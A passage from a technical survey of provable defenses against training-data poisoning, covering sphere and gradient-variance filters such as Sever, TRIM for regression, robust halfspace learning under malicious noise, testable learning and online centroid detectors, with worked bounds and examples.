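A sphere filter centered on the mean of a trusted set tolerates small mistakes in that set better than the defenses that Zeng and colleagues tested. One poisoned point among 100 shifts the center by a hundredth of the distance between that point and the average of the other 99. The defender still needs a limit on that distance, which the fixed range of pixel values provides for images.

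## Filters based on the variance of gradients

Trusted data can keep poisoned points from shifting a filter, but many defenders have none. A filter fitted entirely to the poisoned mixture can still have a worst-case guarantee if it uses a criterion other than each point's distance from a center. One method from robust statistics finds directions in which the data as a whole vary too much and removes the points responsible.

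### Why distance filters weaken with dimension

A sphere filter needs a radius of about √d to keep clean Gaussian data, so the shift that poison can cause grows like ε√d. With 784 features, as in the images of handwritten digits, the radius is about 28, and nearly all clean points lie between 26 and 30 from the mean. At ε = 0.03, poison placed at a single point 28 from the mean shifts the mean by 0.03 · 28/1.03, or about 0.8.

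Diakonikolas and Kane note that the error can also be of order ε√d if the mean is replaced with the median of each feature or with the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the data. Tukey's median, which takes every direction into account, has an error proportional to ε for Gaussian data, but computing it is NP-hard.

The defender does not have to find every outlier. Suppose an attacker adds 300 points to 10,000 clean ones, all at distance 28 in random directions. The defender may be unable to tell them from clean points, but they mostly cancel out and move the mean by only about 0.05. To move it by 0.8, they have to point in nearly the same direction, which increases the variance of the data in that direction.

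### Poison that moves the mean raises the variance

Let w = ε/(1 + ε) be the poison's share of the mixture, and D the distance between the mean of the clean points and the mean of the poisoned points. Along the line through these two means, the variance of the mixture is

(1 − w)s² + wt² + w(1 − w)D²,

where s² and t² are the variances of the clean and the poisoned points along that line. The poison moves the overall mean by δ = wD. Substituting D = δ/w turns the last term into δ²/ε. The other two terms cannot be negative, so if the variance of the mixture is at most V in every direction, then

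δ²/ε ≤ V, and therefore δ ≤ √(εV).

The dimension does not appear in the bound. At ε = 0.03 and V = 1, the mean can move by at most 0.17. In the example with 784 features, the aligned poison raises the variance in its own direction from 1 to about 23, and the defender can find that direction with a standard eigenvector computation.

The practical figure is larger for two reasons. First, the clean sample has variance above 1 in some directions. For 13,007 Gaussian points with 784 features, the largest sample variance is about 1.55, so a filter that keeps the clean data has to allow a shift of about 0.22. Second, the filter deletes some clean points. By the same identity, deleting a share η of the clean points moves their mean by at most s√(η/(1 − η)), which is 0.18 for η = 0.03 and s = 1. Diakonikolas and Kane account for both effects with a condition called stability, which requires the mean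 and variance of the clean sample to stay close to their true values after the removal of any small fraction of points.

If the defender knows only a limit on the variance, no method can guarantee an error of smaller order than √ε. Suppose 97% of the data are at 0 and 3% are at 5.8. The 3% could be poison, which would make the true mean 0, or genuine data from a distribution with a mean of 0.17 and a variance just below 1. The defender sees the same data in both cases, so any estimate is wrong by at least 0.087 in one of them.

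A defender who knows the clean variance exactly can set a tighter limit on the shift, because the term (1 − w)s² then accounts for most of the permitted variance. With s² = 1 and V = 1.1, the limit falls from 0.18 to 0.06. For distributions with variance 1 in every direction and tails no heavier than a Gaussian's, Diakonikolas and Kane give an error bound of order ε√log(1/ε), which is the best possible.

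### From means to trained models

Training a model differs from estimating a mean, but a trained model also depends on an average. At a minimum of the training loss, the average gradient over all the training points is zero. If the clean points alone have an average gradient g at that model, the poisoned points must have an average gradient of −g/ε to cancel it. The variance of the gradients along g is then at least ‖g‖²/ε, so

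‖g‖ ≤ √(εV),

where V is now the largest variance of the gradients in any direction. At ε = 0.03, holding the model at a place where the clean data pull with a force of 0.5 requires a variance of at least 8.3.

This is the idea behind Sever, an algorithm that Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2019), in *Sever*, designed to work with any learner that trains by minimizing a loss. Steinhardt is among them, and they describe the filters that he had analyzed in 2017 as brittle in high dimensions. Sever repeats the following steps:

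1. Train a model on the current data.
2. Compute the gradient of each point's loss at that model and subtract the average gradient.
3. Find the direction in which these centered gradients vary most (the top singular vector of the matrix that contains them).
4. Give each point a score equal to the square of its centered gradient's component in that direction.
5. If the average score is low enough, stop and return the model. Otherwise, draw a threshold uniformly between zero and the highest score, delete every point that reaches it, and start again.

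The random threshold deletes each point with a probability proportional to its score. Estimating a mean is the special case where the loss is half the squared distance to each point. In the example with 10,000 clean points and 300 aligned poisoned ones, each poisoned point has a score of about 739, and the clean points average 1.7. One round deletes all the poisoned points and, on average, about 23 clean ones.

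The outcome is less tidy when the poisoned points have varied scores, but the defender needs only a balance of deletions. If the average score is above 12σ², where σ² is a limit on the variance of the clean gradients, the poisoned points hold at least half of the total score. Each round then deletes at least as many poisoned points as clean ones on average. (The published pseudocode compares the sum of the scores with a multiple of σ, but the proof requires the average score and σ².)

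### What Sever guarantees

Theorem 2.1 allows the attacker to replace εn of the n training points, a stronger attack than adding them. It assumes that each point's loss and the expected loss on clean data are bounded below on a closed set of permitted models. It also requires a set of at least (1 − ε)n good points that satisfy two conditions at every permitted model:

- The variance of their gradients is at most σ² in every direction.
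- Their average gradient is within σ√ε of the gradient of the expected loss.

The conditions have to hold at every model because the attacker influences which one the learner reaches. If the learner always finds a model where the training loss has a slope of at most γ, then with probability at least 9/10, Sever returns a model where the expected loss on clean data has a slope of at most

γ + O(σ√ε).

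More precisely, no permitted direction lowers the expected loss faster than this. For a non-convex loss, such a model may still be a bad one. Corollary 2.3 turns the result into a bound on loss when the set of permitted models is convex and has radius r. If the expected loss is convex, it exceeds its minimum by at most

O((σ√ε + γ)r).

If the expected loss is also strongly convex, meaning it curves upward at a rate of at least ξ in every direction, the excess is O((εσ² + γ²)/ξ). The first bound holds because a convex function cannot drop by more than its slope times the distance traveled.

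The defender must supply σ, which is hard to estimate from the poisoned data because poison inflates the variance. Setting σ too high lets the attacker do more damage, while setting it too low may make the filter keep deleting clean points after the poison is gone. A trusted sample would help, but the limit set by σ must also hold at models the defender has not yet trained. The theoretical algorithm does not require ε as an input.

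The O(·) notation omits constants that matter at realistic values of ε. The proof tracks the number of surviving poisoned points plus deleted clean ones. This total starts at no more than εn and does not rise on average, so the probability that it ever exceeds 10εn is at most 1/10. The filter may therefore delete up to 11εn points. Another step requires at least two thirds of the data to survive, so the proof as written covers ε only up to 1/33, or about 3%.

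At ε = 0.03, combining these limits with the threshold of 12σ² gives a slope of up to about 1.5σ, nearly nine times σ√ε. This guarantee can be empty, because if the squared gradients average at most σ² in every direction, the expected loss already has a slope of at most σ at every model, poisoned or not. At ε = 0.01, the limit on the slope is about 0.8σ. The constants are probably far from the best possible, since the proof was not written to make them small.

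Support vector machines need a separate analysis because Diakonikolas and colleagues could not show that a reasonable number of samples satisfies the conditions of Theorem 2.1 for them. They instead require the average gradient to be accurate only at the best model, and the average loss to be accurate at every model. Their result assumes that the inputs have an average square of at most 1 in every direction and that not too many of them lie near any hyperplane. About d/ε samples are then enough to bring the hinge loss within about ε^(1/4) of its minimum, ignoring logarithms and constants, so halving this error requires a 16-fold reduction in the poisoned fraction.

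The sample requirement for ordinary linear regression is less practical. The informal theorem gives an error of O(√ε) in the weights but requires d⁵/ε² samples, which is more than 10¹⁵ for 410 features and ε = 0.1.

### Results on spam and drug data

Enron has 4,137 training emails, far fewer than the roughly 500,000 that a sample size of d/ε would require at 1% poison. Diakonikolas and colleagues generated 96 versions of an attack by Koh and colleagues and recorded each defense's highest test error. With 1% poison, about 41 emails, Sever's highest error was 7.4%, compared with 3% on clean data. The highest errors ranged from 13.4% to 20.5% for the alternatives, which included filters based on distance from the mean, loss and gradient length, as well as training without a filter.

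At 3% poison, Sever's error stayed at or below 7% for 42 of 48 attacks, but one of the other six raised it to 13.5%. In those six attacks, the model at first classified some of the poisoned emails correctly, with zero hinge loss and therefore zero gradient, so the filter did not delete them. Once the other poison was gone, the model changed, and these emails received high scores. A third round of filtering reduced the error to at most 7.4% on all six attacks.

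The theoretical algorithm runs until the variance is low, but the experiments used a simpler version. It deletes a fixed share of the highest-scoring points in each round, without a random threshold, and stops after a set number of rounds. The share depends on the true value of ε, so this version needs to know ε instead of σ. For classification, it treats each class separately. Theorem 2.1 does not cover this version, and the errors of 7.4% are the worst results among the attacks tried, not upper bounds.

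In the drug-design task, ridge regression predicted how strongly chemical compounds affect a protein, using 3,084 training compounds with 410 features. With 10% poison, Sever had a mean squared error of 1.42, compared with 1.51 to 2.33 for the alternatives and 1.23 on clean data. Its lead over the best alternative was much smaller than on Enron. When the researchers tuned the attacks to get past the other filters, most of those filters did worse than no filter because they removed mainly clean compounds, which increased the poison's influence.

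When the drug data contained small amounts of poison, every method did better than ordinary training did on the clean data. The researchers think the dataset already contained a few natural outliers, which all the filters removed. "Clean" data in such experiments means only that nobody has added poison.

Sever's main assumption, that variance is small in every direction, may fail even without an attack. Diakonikolas and colleagues point out that real data often vary a lot in a few directions and very little in the rest. A single bound σ must be large enough for the direction with the most variance, so it allows the same variance in directions where the data vary little and poison would otherwise stand out.

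### Trimming by loss

For linear regression, a simpler method keeps the points that the model fits best. Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating Machine Learning*, call their version TRIM. It first fits a model to a random subset of n points, where n is the number of clean points. It then selects the n points with the smallest errors under that model, refits the model to them, and repeats until the loss stops falling. A point that TRIM drops in one round can return in a later one.

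TRIM aims for the model and subset of n points that together have the lowest possible loss. Theorem 2 applies to this global optimum. With ε below 1, there are (1 − ε)n clean points on which the optimal model's mean squared error is at most

1/(1 − ε)

times the training loss of the model fitted to all the clean data. The factor is 1.03 at ε = 0.03 and 1.25 at ε = 0.2.

The proof is short. The n clean points are one of the subsets TRIM could choose, so the best subset has a loss no higher than theirs. At most εn points in the best subset are poisoned, so at least (1 − ε)n are clean. The squared errors of these clean points sum to at most n times the clean training loss, and dividing by (1 − ε)n gives the factor of 1/(1 − ε).

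This argument makes no assumption about the distribution of the data and contains no hidden constants, but it does not limit the error on the other εn clean points. For example, if 80 clean points are at x = 0 and 20 are at x = 1, all with y = 0, the clean model is a flat line with no error. If an attacker adds 20 poisoned points at x = 1 with y = 1, a line with slope 1 fits them and the 80 clean points at x = 0 perfectly, so it is as good a solution for TRIM as the flat line. Theorem 2 holds for both lines, but the sloping one is wrong by 1 on a fifth of the clean data.

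Jagielski and colleagues interpret the theorem as a bound on the error over all the clean data, reasoning that the error on most of the data should be close to the error on all of it when ε is small. The example shows how this can fail when a small group of points carries all the information about one feature.

Finding the global optimum is also hard. TRIM always stops, but it may stop at a local minimum, for which there is no guarantee. The underlying problem, least trimmed squares, dates to 1984 work by the statistician Peter Rousseeuw. *Computation of Least Trimmed Squares* (2026) develops a branch-and-bound method for a variant where a penalty determines how many points to drop. The method searches for the global optimum by ruling out groups of subsets.

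In experiments on medicine doses, loan interest rates and house prices, poison made up as much as 20% of the training data, or ε = 0.25. The best attacks multiplied the mean squared error of undefended models by up to 156. With TRIM, the error of ridge and LASSO regression stayed within 1% of the unpoisoned models' error. The researchers optimized these attacks against undefended learners, so the results don't show what an attacker who knew about TRIM could do.

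TRIM also needs the number of poisoned points as an input. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (2020) tried estimates of the poisoned fraction from 0 to 10% and found that TRIM's success depended heavily on choosing the right one. TRIM left poisoned points in the data when the estimate was too low and removed useful clean points when it was too high.

Later methods add assumptions to get stronger conclusions. *Robust regression with covariate filtering* (2020) filters the inputs by their variance before fitting a robust regression, which makes it harder for a few extreme inputs to control the slope. *Quantile-based Loss Filtering for Outlier-Robust Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) filters during training, so each step uses only points with an acceptable loss. Its convergence proof assumes that a single model minimizes the loss on every clean point,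 which rules out noisy measurements and the overlapping classes that made Enron hard to defend.

### Refinements from 2026

Newer work has relaxed some of Sever's requirements, including the need to know σ. *The optimization landscape of robust high-dimensional mean estimation* (Oliveira, Rico and Thompson, 2026) analyzes methods that gradually reduce the weights of suspicious points. When the clean data have the same variance in every direction, these methods achieve the best possible rate without knowing that variance or how heavy the tails are. If the covariance is unknown and doesn't have this form, the error has an additional term of order √ε times the largest standard deviation. The defender still has to choose how much weight to remove, which should be slightly more than the number of outliers.

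Their analysis requires the removable share to be below one third. Zhang and Singer (2026), in *Robust Moment-Based Estimation via Spectral Gradient Reweighting*, reach the same threshold for a method closely related to Sever. They alternate between estimating the average clean gradient and reweighting the points around that estimate. Each round multiplies the error in the estimate by

√(ε/(1 − 2ε)),

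plus a fixed amount that depends on the clean data and the accuracy of the computation. The factor is 0.18 at ε = 0.03 and 0.87 at ε = 0.3, and it reaches 1 at ε = 1/3, where the rounds no longer bring the estimate closer. This is a more informative statement than O(√ε), though the final bound still includes properties of the clean gradients that the defender would have to know. Their algorithm also takes ε as an input.

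For linear regression with Gaussian inputs, the difficulty depends on the condition number κ, the ratio of the inputs' largest variance in any direction to their smallest. *On efficient robust regression with subquadratic samples* (Adil, Błasiok and colleagues, 2026) gives a fast algorithm with a prediction error of O(σ√(εκ)), where σ is now the standard deviation of the noise in the responses. The algorithm needs about d/ε⁴ samples and works only if εκ is below some constant. If that constant were 1 and 3% of the data were poisoned, κ would have to be below about 33.

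Slower algorithms avoid the dependence on κ and reduce the error to about σε log(1/ε), but they need about d²/ε² samples. With 784 features and ε = 0.03, both the slow and fast algorithms need more than half a billion samples, ignoring constant factors, and the fast one needs slightly more. It needs fewer samples only when d exceeds 1/ε², or about 1,100. Adil and colleagues also prove that a broad class of efficient algorithms cannot do much better than σ√(εκ) without roughly d² samples.

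In regression, as in estimating a Gaussian mean, some error remains however large the sample is. *Robust Regression with Adaptive Contamination in Response* (2026) gives this error as order σε when outliers can have any inputs and responses. Regression is easier if the attacker can corrupt only the responses.

### A number for one dataset or a rate for many

The guarantees of Steinhardt and colleagues, Sever and TRIM limit different quantities and require different knowledge.

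| | Certificate for a fixed filter | Sever | TRIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity limited | Training loss on clean and poisoned data | Slope of the expected loss, and excess loss if convex | Error on some (1 − ε)n clean points |
| Form of the bound | A number for one dataset and one filter | A rate with unstated constants | An explicit factor, 1/(1 − ε) |
| What the defender must know | Clean data, the feasible set and ε | σ | The number of poisoned points |
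| What the learner must find | The global minimum of a convex loss | A model where the training loss is nearly flat | The best of all subsets of size n |

On MNIST-1-7, the certificate for the oracle filter limits the training loss to below 0.1 even at ε = 0.3, ten times the largest poisoned fraction that Sever's proof covers. This bound holds only for that dataset and requires a filter that the attacker cannot change. Sever's algorithm works directly on the poisoned data, and its theorem applies to every dataset that meets its conditions. The theorem also limits the expected loss on fresh data, whereas the certificates rely on an approximation to relate training loss to test loss. But the theorem requires accurate gradients at every permitted model, which may take far more data than the defender has.

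A rate is useful for comparing methods. For example, doubling the number of irrelevant features makes a sphere filter about 1.4 times weaker but leaves the bound for a variance filter unchanged, provided that σ stays the same and the sample grows with d. A defender cannot use a rate to predict whether 3% poison will cause an error of 5% or 50%.

The variance argument itself has no unstated constants, so a defender can also use it to compute a number after training. Suppose the loss is smooth and convex, the learner has reached the minimum on the surviving points, and the survivors include at most k poisoned points for every clean one. The defender measures V, the largest variance of the survivors' gradients. For any other model θ′, the average loss of the trained model θ̂ on the surviving clean points is then at most that of θ′ plus

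√(kV) · ‖θ̂ − θ′‖.

With k = 0.03, V = 1 and a distance of 2 between the models, the trained model is at most 0.35 worse. This calculation works on poisoned data and does not require σ. Like TRIM's theorem, it leaves out the clean points that the filter deleted, and the defender still needs another source for the limit on the amount of poison.

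## Filters built from a known clean distribution

The guarantees for gradient filters bound either the excess loss or the slope of the loss. A defender who knows the distribution of the clean inputs can instead bound the error rate on fresh data. This requires far more knowledge than an oracle filter, which uses only the class means. In practice, the defender needs a large sample of clean inputs, which can be unlabeled.

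### Linear classifiers under malicious noise

Learning theorists call linear classifiers halfspaces because the decision boundary divides the input space in two. Much of the work on their robustness assumes malicious noise, a model from 1985. Each training point is clean with probability 1 − η, and with probability η an attacker chooses both its input and its label. As Blanc (2026), in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, recounts, no learner that outputs a deterministic classifier can guarantee an error below

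η/(1 − η).

The limit equals the poisoned fraction ε, the ratio of poisoned to clean points. With three poisoned points for every 100 clean ones, the limit is 3%.

For decades, efficient algorithms tolerated much less noise than this. *Sample-Optimal PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Malicious Noise* (Shen, 2021) cites a 1988 analysis that allows a noise rate of order ε′/d, where ε′ is the target error and d is the number of features. For 784 features and a target error of 10%, that is about one poisoned point in 8,000, ignoring constants.

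In 2009, Klivans, Long and Servedio improved on this by removing outliers. *The Power of Localization for Efficiently Learning Linear Separators with Noise* (Awasthi, Balcan and Long, 2013) describes their method, which filters inputs by variance, much as Sever later filtered gradients. For uniformly distributed inputs, it tolerates a noise rate of order ε′²/log(d/ε′). An older method tolerates ε′/√d, so at a target error ε′ of 10%, outlier removal tolerates more noise only when the number of features d exceeds about 14,000, again ignoring constants. Awasthi and colleagues then reached a rate proportional to ε′, which is within a constant factor of the limit, for log-concave distributions with variance 1 in every direction, a family that includes the standard Gaussian.

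Shen (2024), in *Efficient PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Constant Malicious Noise Rate*, also assumes a large margin between the classes. The learner can then tolerate a constant noise rate, however small the target error. It minimizes a weighted hinge loss, choosing the weights to limit how much corrupted points can distort the gradient. The general limit still holds, but it comes from worst-case distributions that Shen's conditions exclude. *Sum-of-Squares Degree Barriers for the Reweighted-Hinge Method in Robust Halfspace Learning* (2026) proves barriers for this reweighted-hinge method.

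### Counting mistakes when the attacker replaces points

In *The Power of Iterative Filtering for Supervised Learning with (Heavy) Contamination*, Klivans, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2025) study a stronger attacker, who sees n clean points and replaces up to ηn of them. They call this bounded contamination; its older name is nasty noise. They assume that some classifier in a known class, such as linear classifiers, labels all the clean data correctly.

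With unlimited computing time, the learner could pick the classifier that makes the fewest mistakes on the data it receives. The true classifier makes at most ηn mistakes on that data, so the chosen classifier does too. In the worst case, all of these mistakes are on clean points, and the chosen classifier is also wrong on the ηn clean points that the attacker removed. Its error is therefore at most 2η, plus a small sampling error.

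The second η arises because the attacker can remove clean points. Blanc cites a general conversion from *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) that turns a learner with error τ under malicious noise, whatever the distribution, into one that withstands replacement with an error of about τ(1 − η) + η. For τ = η/(1 − η), this is 2η.

Finding the linear classifier with the fewest mistakes is NP-hard in the worst case. The hinge loss is easy to minimize, but it gives distant points too much influence on the weights. Klivans and colleagues reach an error of 2η + ε′ by filtering the data and then solving a different convex problem.

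### The polynomial filter

The method works for any class of classifiers that low-degree polynomials in the features can approximate. Labels are +1 or −1, and a polynomial p approximates a classifier f if the average of (f − p)² under the clean distribution is small. After filtering, the learner finds the polynomial p that minimizes the average of |y − p(x)| over the remaining data, which is a convex problem. It then classifies each input x by whether p(x) is above or below a threshold.

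If an attacker could change only labels, this second phase would work without a filter. But polynomials grow without limit far from the origin, so a single distant input can give even the right polynomial a very large error. The filter has to remove such inputs.

It ignores labels and compares the training inputs with the clean reference sample. It considers every polynomial, up to twice the degree used for classification, whose average absolute value on the reference sample is below a small limit. (A second limit applies to the average square.) The filter then works as follows:

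1. Delete every training point at which one of these polynomials exceeds a fixed large value.
2. Find the polynomial with the highest average over the remaining training points. If this average is within a set tolerance, stop.
3. Otherwise, find a threshold that the polynomial's absolute value exceeds at least twice as often on the training points as on the reference points. Delete the training points above it and return to step 2.

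The filter can always find a threshold in step 3. If large values were less than twice as common in the training data as in the reference data at every threshold, the training average would be within the tolerance and the filter would already have stopped. Clean training points exceed any threshold about as often as reference points do, so at most half of the points deleted in step 3 are clean.

The squared component of a point along a given direction is a polynomial of degree 2, so the filter also detects excess variance. With higher-degree polynomials, it can detect patterns that leave the variance unchanged.

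The proof requires a hypercontractive distribution, meaning one under which polynomials rarely take values far above their average size. Gaussian and other log-concave distributions qualify, as do independent binary features.

### Why the surviving outliers do little harm

Many poisoned points may pass the filter. Let p\* be the polynomial that approximates the true classifier. The defender does not know p\*, but its square must usually be close to 1 on clean data, because the labels are ±1. The polynomial q = (p\*)² − 1 is therefore small on average under the clean distribution. The filter checks all such polynomials, including q, so the average of q over the surviving training points is small too.

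Suppose that 300 of 10,000 training points are poisoned and all 300 survive. Suppose also that the sum of q over all survivors and the sum of |q| over the clean survivors are each at most 10. The sum of q over the outliers is then at most 20, so on them (p\*)² averages at most 1.07 and |p\*| at most about 1.03. An outlier's misfit |y − p\*(x)| is at most 1 + |p\*(x)|, or about 2 on average, which is also the misfit of a clean point with a flipped label. The surviving outliers therefore do about as much harm as an equal number of wrong labels.

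Suppose the filter catches 200 of the 300 poisoned points and deletes one clean point for each. The 100 remaining poisoned points can cause about 100 mistakes. The classifier may also be wrong on the 200 clean points that the filter deleted and the 300 that the attacker replaced. The total is about 600 mistakes on 10,000 clean points, or 6%. With the same one-for-one deletion, the total doesn't change if the filter catches none of the poisoned points or all of them.

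Theorem 4.2 turns this argument into a bound on fresh clean data. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error is at most

2η + ε′.

The algorithm does not need η as an input. The bound increases by the error on clean data of the best classifier in the class. For example, if η = 3% and that error is also 3%, the bound is 9% + ε′.

### The 2η limit and randomized classifiers

Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz proved in 2002 that, in general, no learner that outputs a deterministic classifier can guarantee an error below 2η. At η = 3%, this limit is 6%. Blanc's account of the proof can be adapted to spam. Suppose one mass mailing makes up 6% of all mail, and the learner does not know whether it is spam. An attacker who controls 3% of the data flips half of the mailing's labels. The training data then contains as many "spam" labels as "not spam" labels for this message, whichever answer is true.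 A deterministic classifier must choose one answer, and if it is wrong, its error is 6%.

A classifier that flips a coin for this message has an error of only 3% in both cases. Blanc proved that randomized classifiers can achieve η + ε′ for every class of finite VC dimension (a standard measure of a class's complexity) if the learner knows the distribution of the clean inputs. Without that knowledge, the best possible error is 1.5η, even with unlimited data. At η = 3%, knowing the distribution lowers the best possible error by 1.5 percentage points. Under malicious noise, randomization lowers the limit from ε to ε/2.

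To reach error η, Blanc's learner estimates what fraction of the points the attacker must have changed if a candidate classifier were the true one. It counts labels that contradict the candidate, plus inputs that are more common in the training data than in the known distribution. It then looks for a randomized classifier that disagrees with each candidate at a rate no higher than that candidate's estimate. The true classifier's estimate is at most about η, so the randomized classifier's error is too.

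Blanc had no efficient way to find such a classifier. *Efficient Robust Learning at the Information-Theoretic Limit* (Klivans, Tikhonov and colleagues, 2026) provides one. Its learner uses low-regret online optimization, which Steinhardt and colleagues used to bound the duality gap. In each round, the learner chooses a mixture of candidates and records a classifier based on their weighted vote. The regret bound limits the average error of the recorded classifiers without identifying the true candidate. For each prediction, the final classifier picks one of the recorded classifiers at random. In one version, the learner reruns a polynomial filter every round. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed the proof that this version works with ordinary polynomial approximation.

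The final classifier can sometimes be deterministic. With Gaussian inputs, the learner can divide the input space into many small regions, randomly draw one recorded classifier for each region and always use it there. Good and bad draws then largely cancel out across regions. For ε′ = 0.1 and 95% confidence, this works if no region contains more than 1/738 of the probability. The 6% floor therefore comes from single inputs that are very common, like the mass mailing, and does not apply to Gaussian data.

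### When most of the data may be hostile

In heavy contamination, the attacker can only add points but may add more than there are clean ones. Q is an upper bound on the size of the whole dataset divided by the number of clean points, so Q = 2 allows one poisoned point for every clean one, or ε = 1. The guarantee of Klivans and colleagues depends on opt_total, the lowest error rate that any classifier in the class achieves on the whole dataset, poison included. The error on fresh clean data is at most

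Q · opt_total + ε′.

If a dataset has 10,000 clean and 10,000 poisoned points and opt_total = 5%, the best classifier makes 1,000 mistakes. If all of them are on clean points, it is wrong on 10% of the clean data, as the formula gives for Q = 2. Counting alone is enough to prove this bound for a learner with unlimited computing time and enough data. With the filter, a learner can find a nearly as good classifier in polynomial time for a fixed accuracy.

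The proof uses two sandwiching polynomials, one never below the true classifier and one never above it, with a small average gap between them under the clean distribution. Ordinary polynomial approximation is no longer enough, because an approximating polynomial may be badly wrong on a few rare inputs, and the attacker now has enough points to make those inputs common. The gap between the sandwiching polynomials is also a polynomial, so the filter keeps it small on the surviving data, and both polynomials stay close to the classifier even on poisoned inputs. The filter must also be more selective. At Q = 2 and ε′ = 0.1, at most one in 40 of the points it deletes in step 3 may be clean.

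The bound cannot improve much in general. If the class contains both a classifier and its exact opposite, the attacker can add one point with the opposite label for every clean point. The learner cannot tell which half is clean, so it can do no better than guess. This rules out any guarantee below ½ · Q · opt_total, which would be 5% in the case above. For the class of all classifiers on a finite set of inputs, no guarantee can be better than Q · opt_total.

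Some classes become intractable. A monotone function of binary features never changes from +1 to −1 when a feature switches on, like a rule that never rejects an application for meeting an additional criterion. Suppose that all the clean labels are the same, and the attacker adds an equal number of random inputs with the opposite label. Monotonicity restricts the labels of two inputs only if one has every feature that the other has. With 100 features, the probability that two random inputs are related in this way is below one in a trillion, so a dataset with fewer than about 200,000 clean points has at least a 90% chance of containing no such pair. With 200 features, the same is true up to about 350 billion clean points. When there is no such pair, some monotone function fits all the data perfectly, and opt_total is zero. Under the guarantee, the learner should then have almost no error,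 but it can only guess which label is clean.

### Testing the distributional assumption

All these guarantees assume that the clean inputs follow the reference distribution. Testable learning, which Rubinfeld and Vasilyan introduced in 2023, lets an algorithm check such an assumption. As *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (2026) explains, the algorithm must either learn a good classifier or reject the assumption as false and stop. It must not reject a true assumption.

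The original definition allows rejection for even a tiny violation, a limitation that *Sandwiching Polynomials for Geometric Concepts with Low Intrinsic Dimension* (2026) points out. A tolerant tester has to accept any input distribution within a distance τ of the reference, where the distance is the largest difference in probability that the two assign to any event. The version of Klivans and colleagues runs the polynomial filter and rejects if it deletes more than a share τ + ε′/2 of the data. Otherwise it fits a polynomial to the rest. Whenever it accepts, the error is at most

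opt + τ + ε′,

where opt is the best error in the class. The algorithm may accept data that do not follow the reference distribution, but this bound still holds.

The bound applies to the distribution that produced the training data, including any poison. To use it against poisoning, suppose a share η of the data comes from a distribution the attacker fixed in advance. The true classifier is wrong on at most a share η of the mixture, so opt ≤ η. The clean points make up 1 − η of the mixture, so the error on clean data is at most (η + τ + ε′)/(1 − η). With η and τ both at 3%, this is 6.2% for very small ε′. If the clean inputs follow the reference distribution, the tester must accept this mixture. An attacker who controls more than a share τ of the data may be able to force a rejection, which leaves the defender with no model rather than a bad one.

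### Running times

The table gives the leading terms for Gaussian or uniformly random binary inputs, without constants and logarithms. For monotone functions, the inputs are binary. The last column is for randomized classifiers.

| Class of classifiers | Replacement, error 2η + ε′ | Heavy contamination | Replacement, error η + ε′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersections of k halfspaces | d^(log k/ε′⁸) | d^(Q²k⁶/ε′⁴) | d^(log k/ε′²) |
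| Monotone functions | d^(√d/ε′⁸) | at least 2^(constant · d) | d^(√d/ε′) |

For fixed k and ε′, the times in the first row are polynomial in the number of features, d, which is the usual theoretical standard for an efficient algorithm. But the exponent includes 1/ε′⁸, which is 100 million at ε′ = 0.1. The 2026 algorithm reduces this part of the exponent to 1/ε′², or 100. Its running time for a single halfspace is about d^(1/ε′²), so 784 features would take about 10^289 steps.

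Better algorithms can reduce this running time only so far. If the clean labels may contain errors, the task includes ordinary learning with wrong labels. For intersections of k halfspaces, a broad class of algorithms then needs at least d^(√(log k)/ε′) steps, up to constants in the exponent.

The original algorithm also needs more clean data than is practical. The number of clean points required is of order d^(4ℓ+1)/ε′⁶, where ℓ is the degree of the polynomial. Even for ℓ = 1, this is about 3 × 10²⁰ points at 784 features and ε′ = 0.1, while MNIST-1-7 has 13,007 points.

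Klivans, Tikhonov and colleagues have a second version that needs far fewer training points, but the learner must have a procedure that always finds the classifier with the fewest mistakes. For halfspaces with 784 features, this version needs about 24 million points at the same accuracy, ignoring constants. No known procedure finds that classifier efficiently for every dataset. A defender could use ordinary training instead, but the guarantee would hold only if each run came close enough to the fewest possible mistakes.

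## Bounds for learners updated as data arrive

The guarantees so far apply to a learner that collects its data, filters them and trains once. Many systems instead update their model with every new message or rating, so an attacker can watch the model change and choose each poisoned point in response.

A certificate still holds against an attacker who watches the learner if the learner retrains from scratch every time and the filter is fixed, because M covers every set of εn feasible points, however the attacker chose them. But M limits only the minimum training loss, and a model that takes one small step per point does not minimize the loss on all the data so far, so its loss can exceed M. The order of the points also matters for such a model. If the filter learns from the points it accepts, the feasible set changes during the attack, and a point rejected early may pass later. In the experiments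 in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning* (Wang and Chaudhuri, 2018), attackers who exploited the order of the data did much more damage than those who ignored it.

### A detector that follows its data

Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, analyzed a detector that accepts a point x if it lies within a fixed distance r of a center c. After accepting x, the detector moves its center to c + (x − c)/n. Here n acts as the length of the detector's memory, and a smaller n lets it follow changes in normal traffic more quickly. The attacker can only add data, and wants the detector to accept a particular malicious input currently outside the sphere. This attack is targeted, but the center's position also determines which poison a sphere filter lets through.

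Let D_i be the distance, in radii, that the center has moved toward the malicious input after i poisoned points. An accepted point is at most r from the current center, so it moves the center by at most r/n. If the attacker controls all the traffic, the worst case is therefore

D_i = i/n.

A detector that never forgets gives each new point less weight than the last, which leads to a much lower limit:

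D_i ≤ ln(1 + i/n).

With n = 1,000, an attacker needs 5,000 points to move the center by five radii if the detector discards old points as new ones arrive, and about 147,000 if it keeps them all. Neither formula limits how far the center can eventually move, and a detector that keeps every point adapts more and more slowly to legitimate changes. Kloft and Laskov also simulated a detector that replaces the stored point nearest to the new one. The displacement still grew linearly, and it grew faster in higher dimensions.

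A ceiling appears once clean data keep arriving. Suppose each new point is poisoned with probability ν. In the worst case, a poisoned point pushes the center forward by 1/n radii, while a clean point pulls it back by D/n on average. The two effects balance when ν = (1 − ν)D. After i arrivals, clean and poisoned together, the expected displacement under the optimal attack is

E(D_i) = (1 − c_i) · ν/(1 − ν), where c_i = (1 − (1 − ν)/n)^i.

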